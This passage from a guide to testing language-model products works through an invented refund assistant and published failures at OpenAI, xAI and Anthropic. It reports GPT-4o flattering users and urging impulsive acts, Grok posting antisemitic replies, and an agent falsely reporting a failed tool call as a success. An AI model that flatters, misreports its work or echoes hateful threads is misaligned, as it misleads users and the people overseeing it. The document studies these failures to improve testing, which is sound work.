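Calculating the constants for neural networks is also usually impossible, as Maloyan notes. Developers can instead try many pairs of similar questions and record the largest ratio of output change to input change. That ratio cannot exceed the true constant, but it may be far below it because the sample may miss the worst pair. A bound estimated this way is therefore not a guarantee. Comparing the estimates of K_docs × K_retriever and K_query can still help. If the first is much larger, most of the estimated sensitivity comes through the documents, as with the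 retriever that Ganesh and colleagues studied. The shop should then probably work on retrieval before it rewrites the prompt.

An assistant can have a K_system of zero and still give wrong answers, for example by refusing every refund. Maloyan also proves that a deterministic chain gives the same answer for every wording of a question if its first part gives the same output for every wording and its second part reads only that output. The shop could achieve this by sorting messages into a few categories and passing on only the category. But the category "return of an opened item" leaves out that the blender arrived broken, and Bu and colleagues showed how harmful such omissions can be.

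### What each kind of test can establish

The table sets out how far a pass on each of the shop's tests carries over to the product.

| Test | What a pass supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parser on hand-written replies | The parser handles replies of these forms | The model writes a form that nobody tried |
| Model on chosen passages and notes | The model can make the decision in this context | It decides worse on what the product gives it |
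| Harness with a stand-in model | The harness acts correctly on this reply | The real model seldom gives this reply |
| Second model call on recorded notes from the first | The second call succeeds about this often on real notes | An update changes the notes |
| Whole system on a customer's request | The system succeeds on requests like this one | Other requests fail, or a failure has no clear cause |

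A failed component test is often more informative than a passed one. If the model gets the refund wrong when given the right policy and all the facts, retrieval is unlikely to correct the error.

Finding which part caused a whole-system failure takes a controlled comparison. Xiao and colleagues recommend varying the harness with the model fixed, and varying the model with the context fixed. In their example, a tool call fails and the agent later reports that it succeeded. The model may have misreported a failure recorded in its context, or the harness may have dropped the failure from the history, so that the model's report was false but consistent with its context. Varying how the harness stores or summarises the failed result helps to distinguish these explanations.

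Traces allow a similar comparison for the two-stage refund decision. The shop can save a few hundred notes that the first call wrote for real customers, have someone establish the right decision in each case, and run only the second call on them. This estimates the missing 80% directly and takes one model call per case. The developers can then run the second call again with the original conversation added to each note. If its success rate rises to nearly 98%, the notes were leaving out something it needed. If the rate stays near 80%, the real cases are probably harder than the ones the developers invented, and rewriting the notes won't help. The shop has to record new notes whenever someone changes the first call's model or instructions, because the saved ones are then out of date.

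## Three product failures that testing did not catch

The shop example is invented, but three AI companies have published accounts of real changes that passed their checks and then failed in use. The causes were quite different, and only some of them are evidence of a weakness in component tests.

### OpenAI: a sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

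This case involves a combination of training changes rather than prompt wording. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, and training makes those that score well on several reward signals more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

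A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.08 in favour of the flattering reply. The candid reply still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards flattery. This is close to the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described in 2015, which also worked through training.

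But OpenAI tested the combined model too. Results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

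The A/B test could provide only weak evidence about this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery should get good ratings from users.

Accounts of the experts' warning differ. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed it outside the formal testing, but the warning would then have been more specific than OpenAI's version suggests.

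OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. Staff then examined the update and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, similarly blamed a focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave the explanation involving several changes a few days later. It reported no experiment that removed the training changes one at a time, so their combined effect is a plausible but unproven cause.

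The restored version was a poor baseline. It dated from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it rather than an older version, which would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a company compares each update only with the one before, a model can change a lot over several updates without failing any comparison.

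Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was feasible before the failure.

### xAI: old instructions in the Grok bot

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which people on the social network X can bring into a thread by tagging it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had added deprecated instructions to the model's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The underlying model hadn't changed. xAI switched the bot off about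 16 hours after the update.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which remove one element at a time to measure its effect, and other experiments on the instructions. It blamed three lines:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response.
- One told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

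According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones.

The problem with the line about tone would be hard to catch in an ordinary test, because the line produces a friendly reply in a friendly thread and causes trouble only in a hateful one. The kitchen shop could make the same mistake by telling its assistant to match the customer's tone and then testing it only on polite customers.

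xAI published the added instructions, about a dozen lines in all, but not how often Grok misbehaved with and without each one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one of the three lines would have been enough or whether they did harm only together.

xAI didn't say whether the code update of 7 July went through its standard testing procedure. By xAI's account, staff evaluate a new model by itself, connect it to the bot, and then test the whole system, including its system prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. If the update skipped this procedure, even the end-to-end tests covered a different context from the one the bot had on X after the update.

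#### A rival explanation

xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt in the days before the incident. The new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Czopek thinks that Grok's instructions and the material it draws on both probably played a role. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, adds that Grok was supposed to substantiate such claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

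xAI's explanation doesn't blame this change. Yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that xAI removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, although the prompt for the newer Grok 4 contained a similar one. Removing it may have been a precaution.

New York Times reporters later asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using each of its successive system prompts in turn, and found that the answers had shifted to the right, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's political answers, but it doesn't show that they caused the praise of Hitler.

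Some evidence supports xAI's version. xAI said that no other service built on its models had the problem, and Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that people could still use Grok privately while its X account was frozen. This suggests that the cause lay more in the bot's surroundings than in the model, though offensive replies in private conversations would have attracted less notice. But Engadget reports that users didn't prompt some of the Nazi references, and echoing users' posts doesn't fully explain those. Both explanations could be true, since the old instructions may have done more harm alongside the new permission than alone.

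#### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the code, and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also added monitoring and pre-release checks, and said it would publish the new system prompt.

This failure happened even though xAI had already published Grok's system prompt. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* describes how, in May 2025, Grok answered innocuous questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then made the prompt public, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A published prompt doesn't show lines that other code adds later. Comparing the text that reaches the model with the approved text would reveal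 those lines, and this check doesn't require running the model.

The July failure then led to another through web search. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI edited the prompt again, telling the model to rely on its own analysis and not on beliefs that earlier versions of Grok had stated.

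The company still relies partly on the public to find problems. In a risk framework published that August, xAI (2025) gave Grok's presence on X as an example of real-world evaluation. Real users try things that testers don't, but they also see the failures first. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) lists events that may call for a new evaluation, such as a model update, a serious incident or a riskier integration, but the list doesn't mention prompt edits by name. That framework deals mainly with severe risks such as biological weapons, so xAI may have separate rules for everyday changes to the bot.

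### Anthropic: three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026 many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Dates | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
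| Dropping old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | One evaluation fell by 3% |

The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

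#### Reasoning effort

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so it made medium the default.

Users noticed the loss. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change. The tests had measured the loss in quality, at least roughly, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

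#### The caching bug

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available at each turn. The API also caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper, but discards it after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which someone returning to a 900,000-token session after an hour could use up a significant part of their usage limit with a single message.

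Anthropic's remedy was to drop old reasoning when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The API would have to process the whole input again anyway, so a shorter history would save money and time. Claude Code was supposed to do this once and then keep reasoning as usual.

Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose one of the shop's developers comes back from a long lunch, and the agent works through five more turns on the cancel function. It should have its reasoning from all five turns, but it has only the latest block. It may no longer have its reason for adding an ownership check, and may remove the check. If a developer sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning about the current step.

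Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made some people's usage limits run out faster than expected, because each request with missing reasoning no longer matched the cache.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To expose the bug, a test had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, or simulate the delay, and then continue for at least two turns. The faulty version behaved as designed on the first turn, so a test that resumed an old session and checked only one reply would have passed.

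A fairly simple component test could have found the bug, though, if it had used the right history. The test could have replaced the model with scripted replies and counted the blocks of reasoning in each request. The count should rise as the session continues, but with the bug it would stay at one.

Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

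Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. One bug is weak evidence about the two models in general, but the need for other repositories fits Yu and colleagues' findings on rules that exist only in another file.

#### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt for its launch. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

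Anthropic's first evaluations missed the 3% drop. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't state how many evaluations it ran, and running more makes it more likely that at least one will show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely to explain a similar drop in two models, but whether a test can reliably detect a drop this small depends on its sample size. Anthropic also said the line caused the harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might do more or less harm in another prompt.

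The limit on text between tool calls may have done more damage than the limit on final responses, because it had no exception for tasks that need detail. An agent can use that text to record what it has found and what it plans to do next, and it rereads those notes at later steps. Anthropic hasn't published a test that separates the effects of the two limits.

InfoQ reports that one user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and four other suspected problems, and saw better results. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted all five problems at once, so the improvement doesn't show which of them mattered.

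#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

These measures address the length limit better than the caching bug. The display change also hid that bug in the public version, so staff might have missed it even if they had all used that version. Giving the code reviewer more repositories addresses the bug more directly, but the published list includes no specific plan to test resumed sessions.

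### Which tests could have caught the failures

The table compares what each company knew before release.

| Failure | Tests of separate parts | Tests of the assembled system | Known warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Each training change looked beneficial | Looked good, but none measured sycophancy | Experts thought the model felt off |
| Grok's old instructions | Usual procedure tests the model alone | Unclear whether any covered the update | None reported |
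| Lower reasoning effort | None reported | Slightly worse results, much faster | The test results themselves |
| Caching bug | Unit tests passed | Passed, but missed the relevant state | None reported |
| Length limit | None reported | No regression in the first evaluations | None reported |

The Grok failure comes closest to a breakdown of the isolation assumption. No amount of testing the model alone could have shown xAI how the model would respond to instructions that nobody expected it to read. OpenAI's separate tests of its training changes were similarly misleading. But OpenAI then tested the combined model and still missed the problem, so it needed a different measure more than a larger system to test.

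The caching bug shows that end-to-end tests miss a fault if none of them puts the system into the state that triggers it. The length limit got through testing because the first evaluations didn't include the one that later showed the drop.

Better tests might not have prevented the other mistakes. InfoQ writes that Anthropic's internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems, but those evaluations had shown that lower effort made results slightly worse. OpenAI had heard doubts from its experts. Both companies gave these warnings less weight than more favourable numbers. Such decisions look worse in hindsight than they did at the time, because companies rarely publish reports on releases that raised similar doubts and turned out fine.

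### What published failures leave out

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which decide what to disclose. xAI named the lines it blamed but withheld the measurements. It had also released Grok 4 without the usual safety report and, according to Fortune (2025), gave no details of the internal evaluations it said it had run. Anthropic's report gives unusually specific dates and versions, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspects the company dropped old reasoning more to cut its own costs than to reduce waiting times.

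An independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files by Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. This supports the users' impression that its behaviour had changed, but the analysis can't easily separate the effects of Anthropic's three changes.

Even completely candid failure reports wouldn't show what share of harmful changes component tests catch, because companies seldom publish a list of the changes they stopped. If a company's tests missed five harmful changes, they may have caught 95 others, which would mean they stop 95%, or only five others, which would mean they stop half. The public reports about the five missed changes could be identical in both cases.

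The number of missed failures is also uncertain, because all of these were discovered by people who happened to notice them. One commenter quoted by InfoQ says that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with the agent, but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. If an update made a coding agent more likely to leave out ownership checks, the code would still run, and there might be no complaints to investigate.

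## Choosing variations that test a component in its context

Running the existing tests more often would not have exposed the caching bug in Claude Code, because none of them reached the state that triggered it. The kitchen shop's tests can miss bugs for the same reason. Its assistant can receive far more combinations of history, documents, tools and wording than anyone could try, so the developers have to choose which ones to test.

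### Metamorphic tests

The developers rarely have a marked answer for every context they might try. A metamorphic test gets around this by running the system on two related inputs and checking how the outputs relate. It needs an edit and a rule for what the edit should do to the output. The shop could use these two:

- The output should stay the same. The developers ask about the opened blender, add a page on descaling kettles to the help pages, and ask again. The assistant should send the same action to the parser.
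- The output should change. The customer bought the blender 20 days ago, and the returns page allows 30 days. The developers change 30 to 14 and ask again. The assistant should no longer start a return.

The shop needs both kinds of test. An assistant that refuses everyone would pass the kettle test but fail the other, because its answer never changes.

In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) ran 28,500 such tests on a system that retrieves documents and answers questions with GPT-5-mini. They used 11 kinds of edit, including typos, off-topic sentences, false statements and new boundaries between passages. Some edits changed the documents or the retriever's settings before the search. Others changed the passages after retrieval, so the retriever couldn't have caused a failure. Between 4.9% and 10.2% of tests failed, depending on the dataset and the stage of the edit.

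In one failure, the system was asked what obstacle Emily had faced in her marathon training. It first answered, correctly, that she had sprained her ankle. After an edit that only moved the boundaries between passages, it retrieved a different passage and answered that she had struggled to fit running around a full-time job.

Edits before and after retrieval mostly exposed different faults. On the four financial datasets, only 12% to 18% of faults showed up at both stages. The shop should therefore edit its help pages as well as the passages the model reads.

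The failure rates may not carry over to other products. The system normally gave the model only one passage, and about a third of the faults from edits before retrieval disappeared when it gave the model five. Oddly, on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about company finances, six quite different edits to the retrieved passages, from typos to fragments of code, each caused failures in exactly 4.3% of tests. The same fragile questions may have failed each time, or GPT-5-mini may sometimes change these answers without any edit. Rerunning each question unedited would help distinguish these explanations. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly in ten trials, which reduces such random changes but doesn't eliminate them.

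False statements caused the most failures, up to 27.6% on one dataset, but some of these failures are debatable. The edit added a false statement without removing the true one, and a system failed if it repeated its original answer, even though it may have had good reason to trust the original statement. The shop's test should therefore replace the 30-day rule with a 14-day rule rather than include both.

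#### False alarms and missed errors

A rewording can accidentally change the meaning, and the test then reports a fault even though the system behaved correctly. For example, if a paraphrase turns "I opened the blender" into "I used the blender", the correct refund decision may change.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how common false alarms are. They ran about 561,000 tests on three older models, including a version of GPT-4, and 18% of the tests failed. They checked 967 failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one edit misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?"

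Repeating a test doesn't get rid of false alarms caused by bad edits. When Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times in all, 46% of these false alarms failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. The edits themselves need to be checked, and Kim and colleagues used a model to judge whether each one had left the necessary evidence intact. On a sample of 100 tests, two of the researchers agreed with its judgments 93% to 95% of the time.

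A language model that marks answers can raise false alarms too. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes a program that generates documents and questions, runs them through a whole retrieval system, and has a language model judge the answers. The program reported 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs, but the judge's precision was 80.6%, so roughly 4,200 of those failures were probably false alarms. Real PDF files exposed many more failures than generated documents did, which is a reason for the shop to test with its own help pages.

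Metamorphic tests also miss answers that are wrong in the same way both times. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' cases, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the test failed, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In a further 11%, the original answer was right but the test failed, and some of these failures were faults that checking the original answers would have missed.

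Kim and colleagues report much better detection, with F1 scores of 0.927 to 1.000, compared with at most 0.570 for common metrics that rate one answer at a time. But they had removed every question the system originally got wrong, so a changed answer was nearly always wrong. The shop can't assume its assistant's original answers are correct.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test doesn't identify a particular line of code either. Finding the cause takes further controlled edits.

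### Swapping one item in the context

Suppose the assistant makes more mistakes when the retriever returns last year's returns policy along with this year's. Deleting the old policy helps, but it also shortens the context and moves the text around it. To separate these effects, the developers can replace the old policy with irrelevant text of the same length at the same position, such as instructions for descaling a kettle. They then run the same cases in three versions, here with invented results:

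| Context | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Old policy included | 74% |
| Kettle instructions in its place | 90% |
| Nothing in its place | 92% |

The 16 points between the old policy and the kettle instructions are due to what the policy says, and the other 2 are due to the extra text. If the last two figures were 76% and 92%, removing the old policy would be the wrong priority, because any passage of that length would do nearly as much harm.

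The replacement text has to be ordinary and irrelevant. A long run of spaces can itself worsen the model's performance, and kettle instructions are a poor choice if the customer has also mentioned a kettle. Using several replacement texts reduces the risk that an unusual one skews the result.

The model also has to use the item being tested. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a task meant to measure the value of a tool, in which the agent worked for 41 turns without calling it. Comparing results with and without the tool on that task would have shown nothing about its value. Jarmak recommends excluding such tasks under a rule fixed before anyone sees the results.

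Removing a component and replacing it are different tests, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. *Agents that Matter* (2026) examined systems in which several agents share a task. Removing the orchestrator, which directs the other agents, lowered success by an estimated 16 to 34 points in systems that had one. Replacing the orchestrator's model with another generally changed success by between −4 and +3 points. These systems needed an orchestrator, but the choice of model mattered little. Similarly, the shop can remove the order lookup to see whether the assistant needs it, or replace the lookup's result with another order's details to see whether the assistant uses the result.

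These edits reveal faults that depend on one item, but only if someone thinks to edit that item.

### Removing lines from a system prompt

Ablation means removing each element in turn to find unsuspected causes. For a system prompt of 20 lines, developers run their evaluation on the full prompt and then on 20 shorter versions, each with one line missing. Anthropic found the harm from its length limit this way, but only after widening its set of evaluations.

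Counting the errors that a component should prevent can be more informative than an overall score. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did this for an agent on 241 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Removing the program that checked actions before running them raised the number of tasks with the kind of error it targeted from 0 to 30, and removing the agent's memory raised the number with memory-related errors from 14 to 48. Each reduced version ran only once, but increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

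Line-by-line ablation misses lines that back each other up. Suppose one line of the shop's prompt tells the assistant to check the purchase date, and another tells it never to refund an order it hasn't looked up. Either line is enough to make the model call the order lookup. Let s be the share of correct decisions:

- s(both lines) = 95%
- s(date line only) = 95%
- s(lookup line only) = 95%
- s(neither) = 70%

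Removing either line changes nothing, so both look useless. A developer who then deletes both loses 25 points. The missing information is the interaction between the lines,

s(both) − s(date only) − s(lookup only) + s(neither) = 95 − 95 − 95 + 70 = −25 points,

which would be zero if their effects simply added up. Calculating it requires a run without either line, and line-by-line ablation never includes one.

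Ablation does better at detecting two lines that are harmful only in combination, because removing either one restores the score. A developer who tested each line in an otherwise empty prompt would miss the problem.

Jarmak points out that an ablation result holds only for the configuration in which the component was removed. Testing all combinations of 20 lines would take 2²⁰ prompts, or more than a million. Testing only the 190 pairs would still take many evaluations. The shop could start by removing groups of related lines, such as everything about refunds, which would expose lines within a group that duplicate each other's effect.

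Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, so for a long block of instructions, the developers should use the same kind of replacement text they used for the old policy.

### Covering arrays

Faults can also depend on combinations of settings across the whole system. Suppose the shop wants to vary five things:

| Digit | Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History length | none | 5 messages | 40 messages |
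| 2 | Phrasing | "send back" | "return" | with typos |
| 3 | System prompt | current | with 60-word limit | – |
| 4 | Last year's policy | absent | present | – |
| 5 | Tool list | order lookup | lookup and gift cards | – |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. A covering array is a smaller set in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. These nine configurations are enough:

00110, 01000, 02001, 10000, 11101, 12011, 20001, 21010, 22100.

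For example, 12011 has a history of 5 messages, a question with typos, the current system prompt, last year's policy and the longer tool list.

To check one pair of factors, take history length and last year's policy, the first and fourth digits. There are six combinations, and each occurs:

| History | Policy absent | Policy present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 01000 | 00110 |
| 5 messages | 10000 | 12011 |
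| 40 messages | 20001 | 21010 |

The other nine pairs of factors pass the same check. No smaller set would work, because history length and phrasing alone have nine combinations.

Changing one factor at a time from the starting configuration would take eight configurations, only one fewer. But those eight would never pair a long history with last year's policy, so they would miss a fault that occurs only with both.

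The nine configurations can still miss faults that occur only when three particular settings are combined. For example, none of them combines the 60-word limit, last year's policy and the longer tool list. They cover 84 of the 134 possible three-way combinations. Covering all 134 would take at least 18 configurations, because the settings for history length, phrasing and any one other factor can be combined in at least 18 ways.

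Unlike most ordinary software, a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The 60-word limit and last year's policy occur together only in configuration 00110. If that pair causes a wrong decision 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the error. The developers therefore need to run each configuration several times and on several questions.

A failing configuration contains ten pairs of settings that could be responsible. The developers can find the cause by changing one setting back at a time. They can also use the array for metamorphic testing. If last year's policy has a clear date and nothing in the added history affects the case, the correct refund decision is the same in all nine configurations, so any disagreement is a fault.

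*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate these arrays, including ACTS and PICT, so testers don't need to construct them by hand. Testers can exclude impossible combinations, such as an empty history that contains an earlier refusal, and can prioritize the configurations if there is no time to run them all.

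There is little direct evidence on how many faults covering arrays find in language-model systems. Romanou and colleagues found that two changes together can do much more damage than either alone. This is a good reason to test pairs, but it doesn't show that these nine configurations would find more faults than nine chosen at random.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Replay uses contexts that the product has produced, taken from the traces the harness records, whereas the developers invented every setting in the array. To test a change, they rerun a recorded conversation with the changed component live and supply recorded outputs for the parts they want to hold fixed.

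Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replayed six recorded failures of small agents. In one, an agent issued a refund whose amount came from the order number. The repaired refund tool has a cap, and the replay tests whether it blocks the payment by running the tool live on the model's recorded request. In all six cases, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. A test that used recordings for every part, including the tool, failed on both versions because the repaired tool never ran.

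Chawla and Koul then made 192 small artificial changes to the repaired tools, one at a time. Replay detected 51 of them. Another 110 could not be detected with these recordings, either because the recorded input never reached the changed code or because the decision on that input stayed the same. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests did not check. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Still, one recorded refund covers only one path through the code, so the shop would need recordings of many cases.

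The six failures are also an easy test, because Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together and simulated the models with programs that always return the same output.

Replay can test a new prompt or model as well as new code. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which a new model receives the recorded tool outputs and a report compares its conclusions with the old model's at each step. Kohl and colleagues recommend that developers start from a complaint, use the recorded conversation to write a test that reproduces the problem, and then change the agent until the test passes.

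Recorded conversations contain names, addresses and order details, so the shop has to remove personal data before storing them. Replacing a name changes the context slightly, and even a change this small can affect a model's behaviour, as the Aithos experiment with company names showed. The shop should therefore check that a redacted recording still reproduces the original fault.

#### When a replay stops being valid

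Suppose the old assistant started a return and the customer replied, "Thanks, where do I print the label?" With a new system prompt, the assistant asks for a photo of the blender first. The recorded reply doesn't answer that request, so continuing the replay tests the assistant on a conversation that wouldn't have happened.

A recorded result o followed some action a, so it is a sample from P(o | a). If the changed assistant takes a different action a′, continuing the test requires a sample from P(o | a′), which the recording doesn't contain. The new action is still worth examining because everything up to that point was real, but the later steps lose their value.

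A recorded conversation stops being a valid test once the changed assistant takes a different action from the recorded one. If the assistant takes the recorded action 90% of the time at each step, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of eight-step conversations stay valid to the end. These are a biased sample because the change made the least difference in them, so a high pass rate on them is weak evidence that the new prompt is safe.

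A replay program should therefore detect when the new run departs from the recording. Chawla and Koul's program stops if the number of calls to a recorded component changes. This check alone would miss calls made in a different sequence, or the assistant looking up the wrong order. Comparing the tool's name and arguments with the recording would catch the wrong lookup.

Some later results may still be usable. Jarmak explains that if the harness records which inputs each step used, a program can discard the results that depended on the changed step and keep the rest. For instance, a different greeting doesn't invalidate the customer's purchase date.

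Another solution is to stop using the recording at the point of change. *ControlScope* (2026) describes reconstructing the recorded steps in an isolated workspace, so that later results come from the agent's new actions. The shop could do this with a test copy of its order database. It would also need a person or another model to play the customer, and a simulated customer may be more patient or clearer than a real one.

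Stored recordings are enough to check what the current assistant has done, such as whether it ever started a return without looking up the order. Testers have to run a new version live to find out whether it is worse, as *AgentAssay* (2026) points out.

### Gradual release

Real customers do things that no test or recording includes. In a gradual release, the shop starts with an A/B test on a small share of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Each customer should stay on one version. Otherwise, the new version may respond to a history that the old one wrote, and its results would partly reflect the old version.

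A live trial can catch faults that depend on unexpected phrasing, unusual histories or interactions between settings that nobody thought to combine. It also lets the conversation develop naturally after the assistant's new replies, which replay can't do. But the trial has to be long enough, since a two-day trial won't include a customer who comes back to a conversation after a week.

The shop also has to measure more than average accuracy. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but is unacceptable because it adds a 4% regression on a rule such as not leaking personal data. Song recommends checking every production run against written rules and separately tracking prohibited actions and cases where the agent needlessly declined to decide. Song proposes this method without a controlled experiment to show how many faults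 it catches.

Complaints don't reveal every wrong decision, because a customer who wrongly gets a refund has no reason to complain, and one who is wrongly refused may just shop elsewhere. The shop should have someone check a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody disputed.

If the new version has a fault, it harms the customers in the trial. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and the new version wrongly refuses a refund in 2% of them. A full release would produce 400 wrong refusals a day, while a trial with 1% of conversations would produce four. Those four customers still didn't agree to test anything, and four extra refusals may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

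In the Claude Code case, Anthropic said it could find the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It then reset usage limits for all subscribers, which gave back some of what they had lost. The shop could similarly review every refusal from the trial and pay the refunds it owes. It could also have a person approve refusals before customers see them, though this would take more staff time.

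The shop must be able to undo the release quickly. Song suggests restoring the prompts, tools, documents and policies together, because an old prompt with new documents is another untested context. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. The shop should block those in code before the trial starts, because even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

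## How many runs a test needs, and when a difference counts

When the kitchen shop releases a new version gradually, a few extra wrong refusals could come from the new version or from chance. Chance also affects tests before release. An assistant that decides a borderline refund case correctly 70% of the time will pass that case three times in a row 34% of the time. Ten passes out of ten are more reassuring, but an assistant that fails 26% of the time would still pass all ten about one time in twenty.

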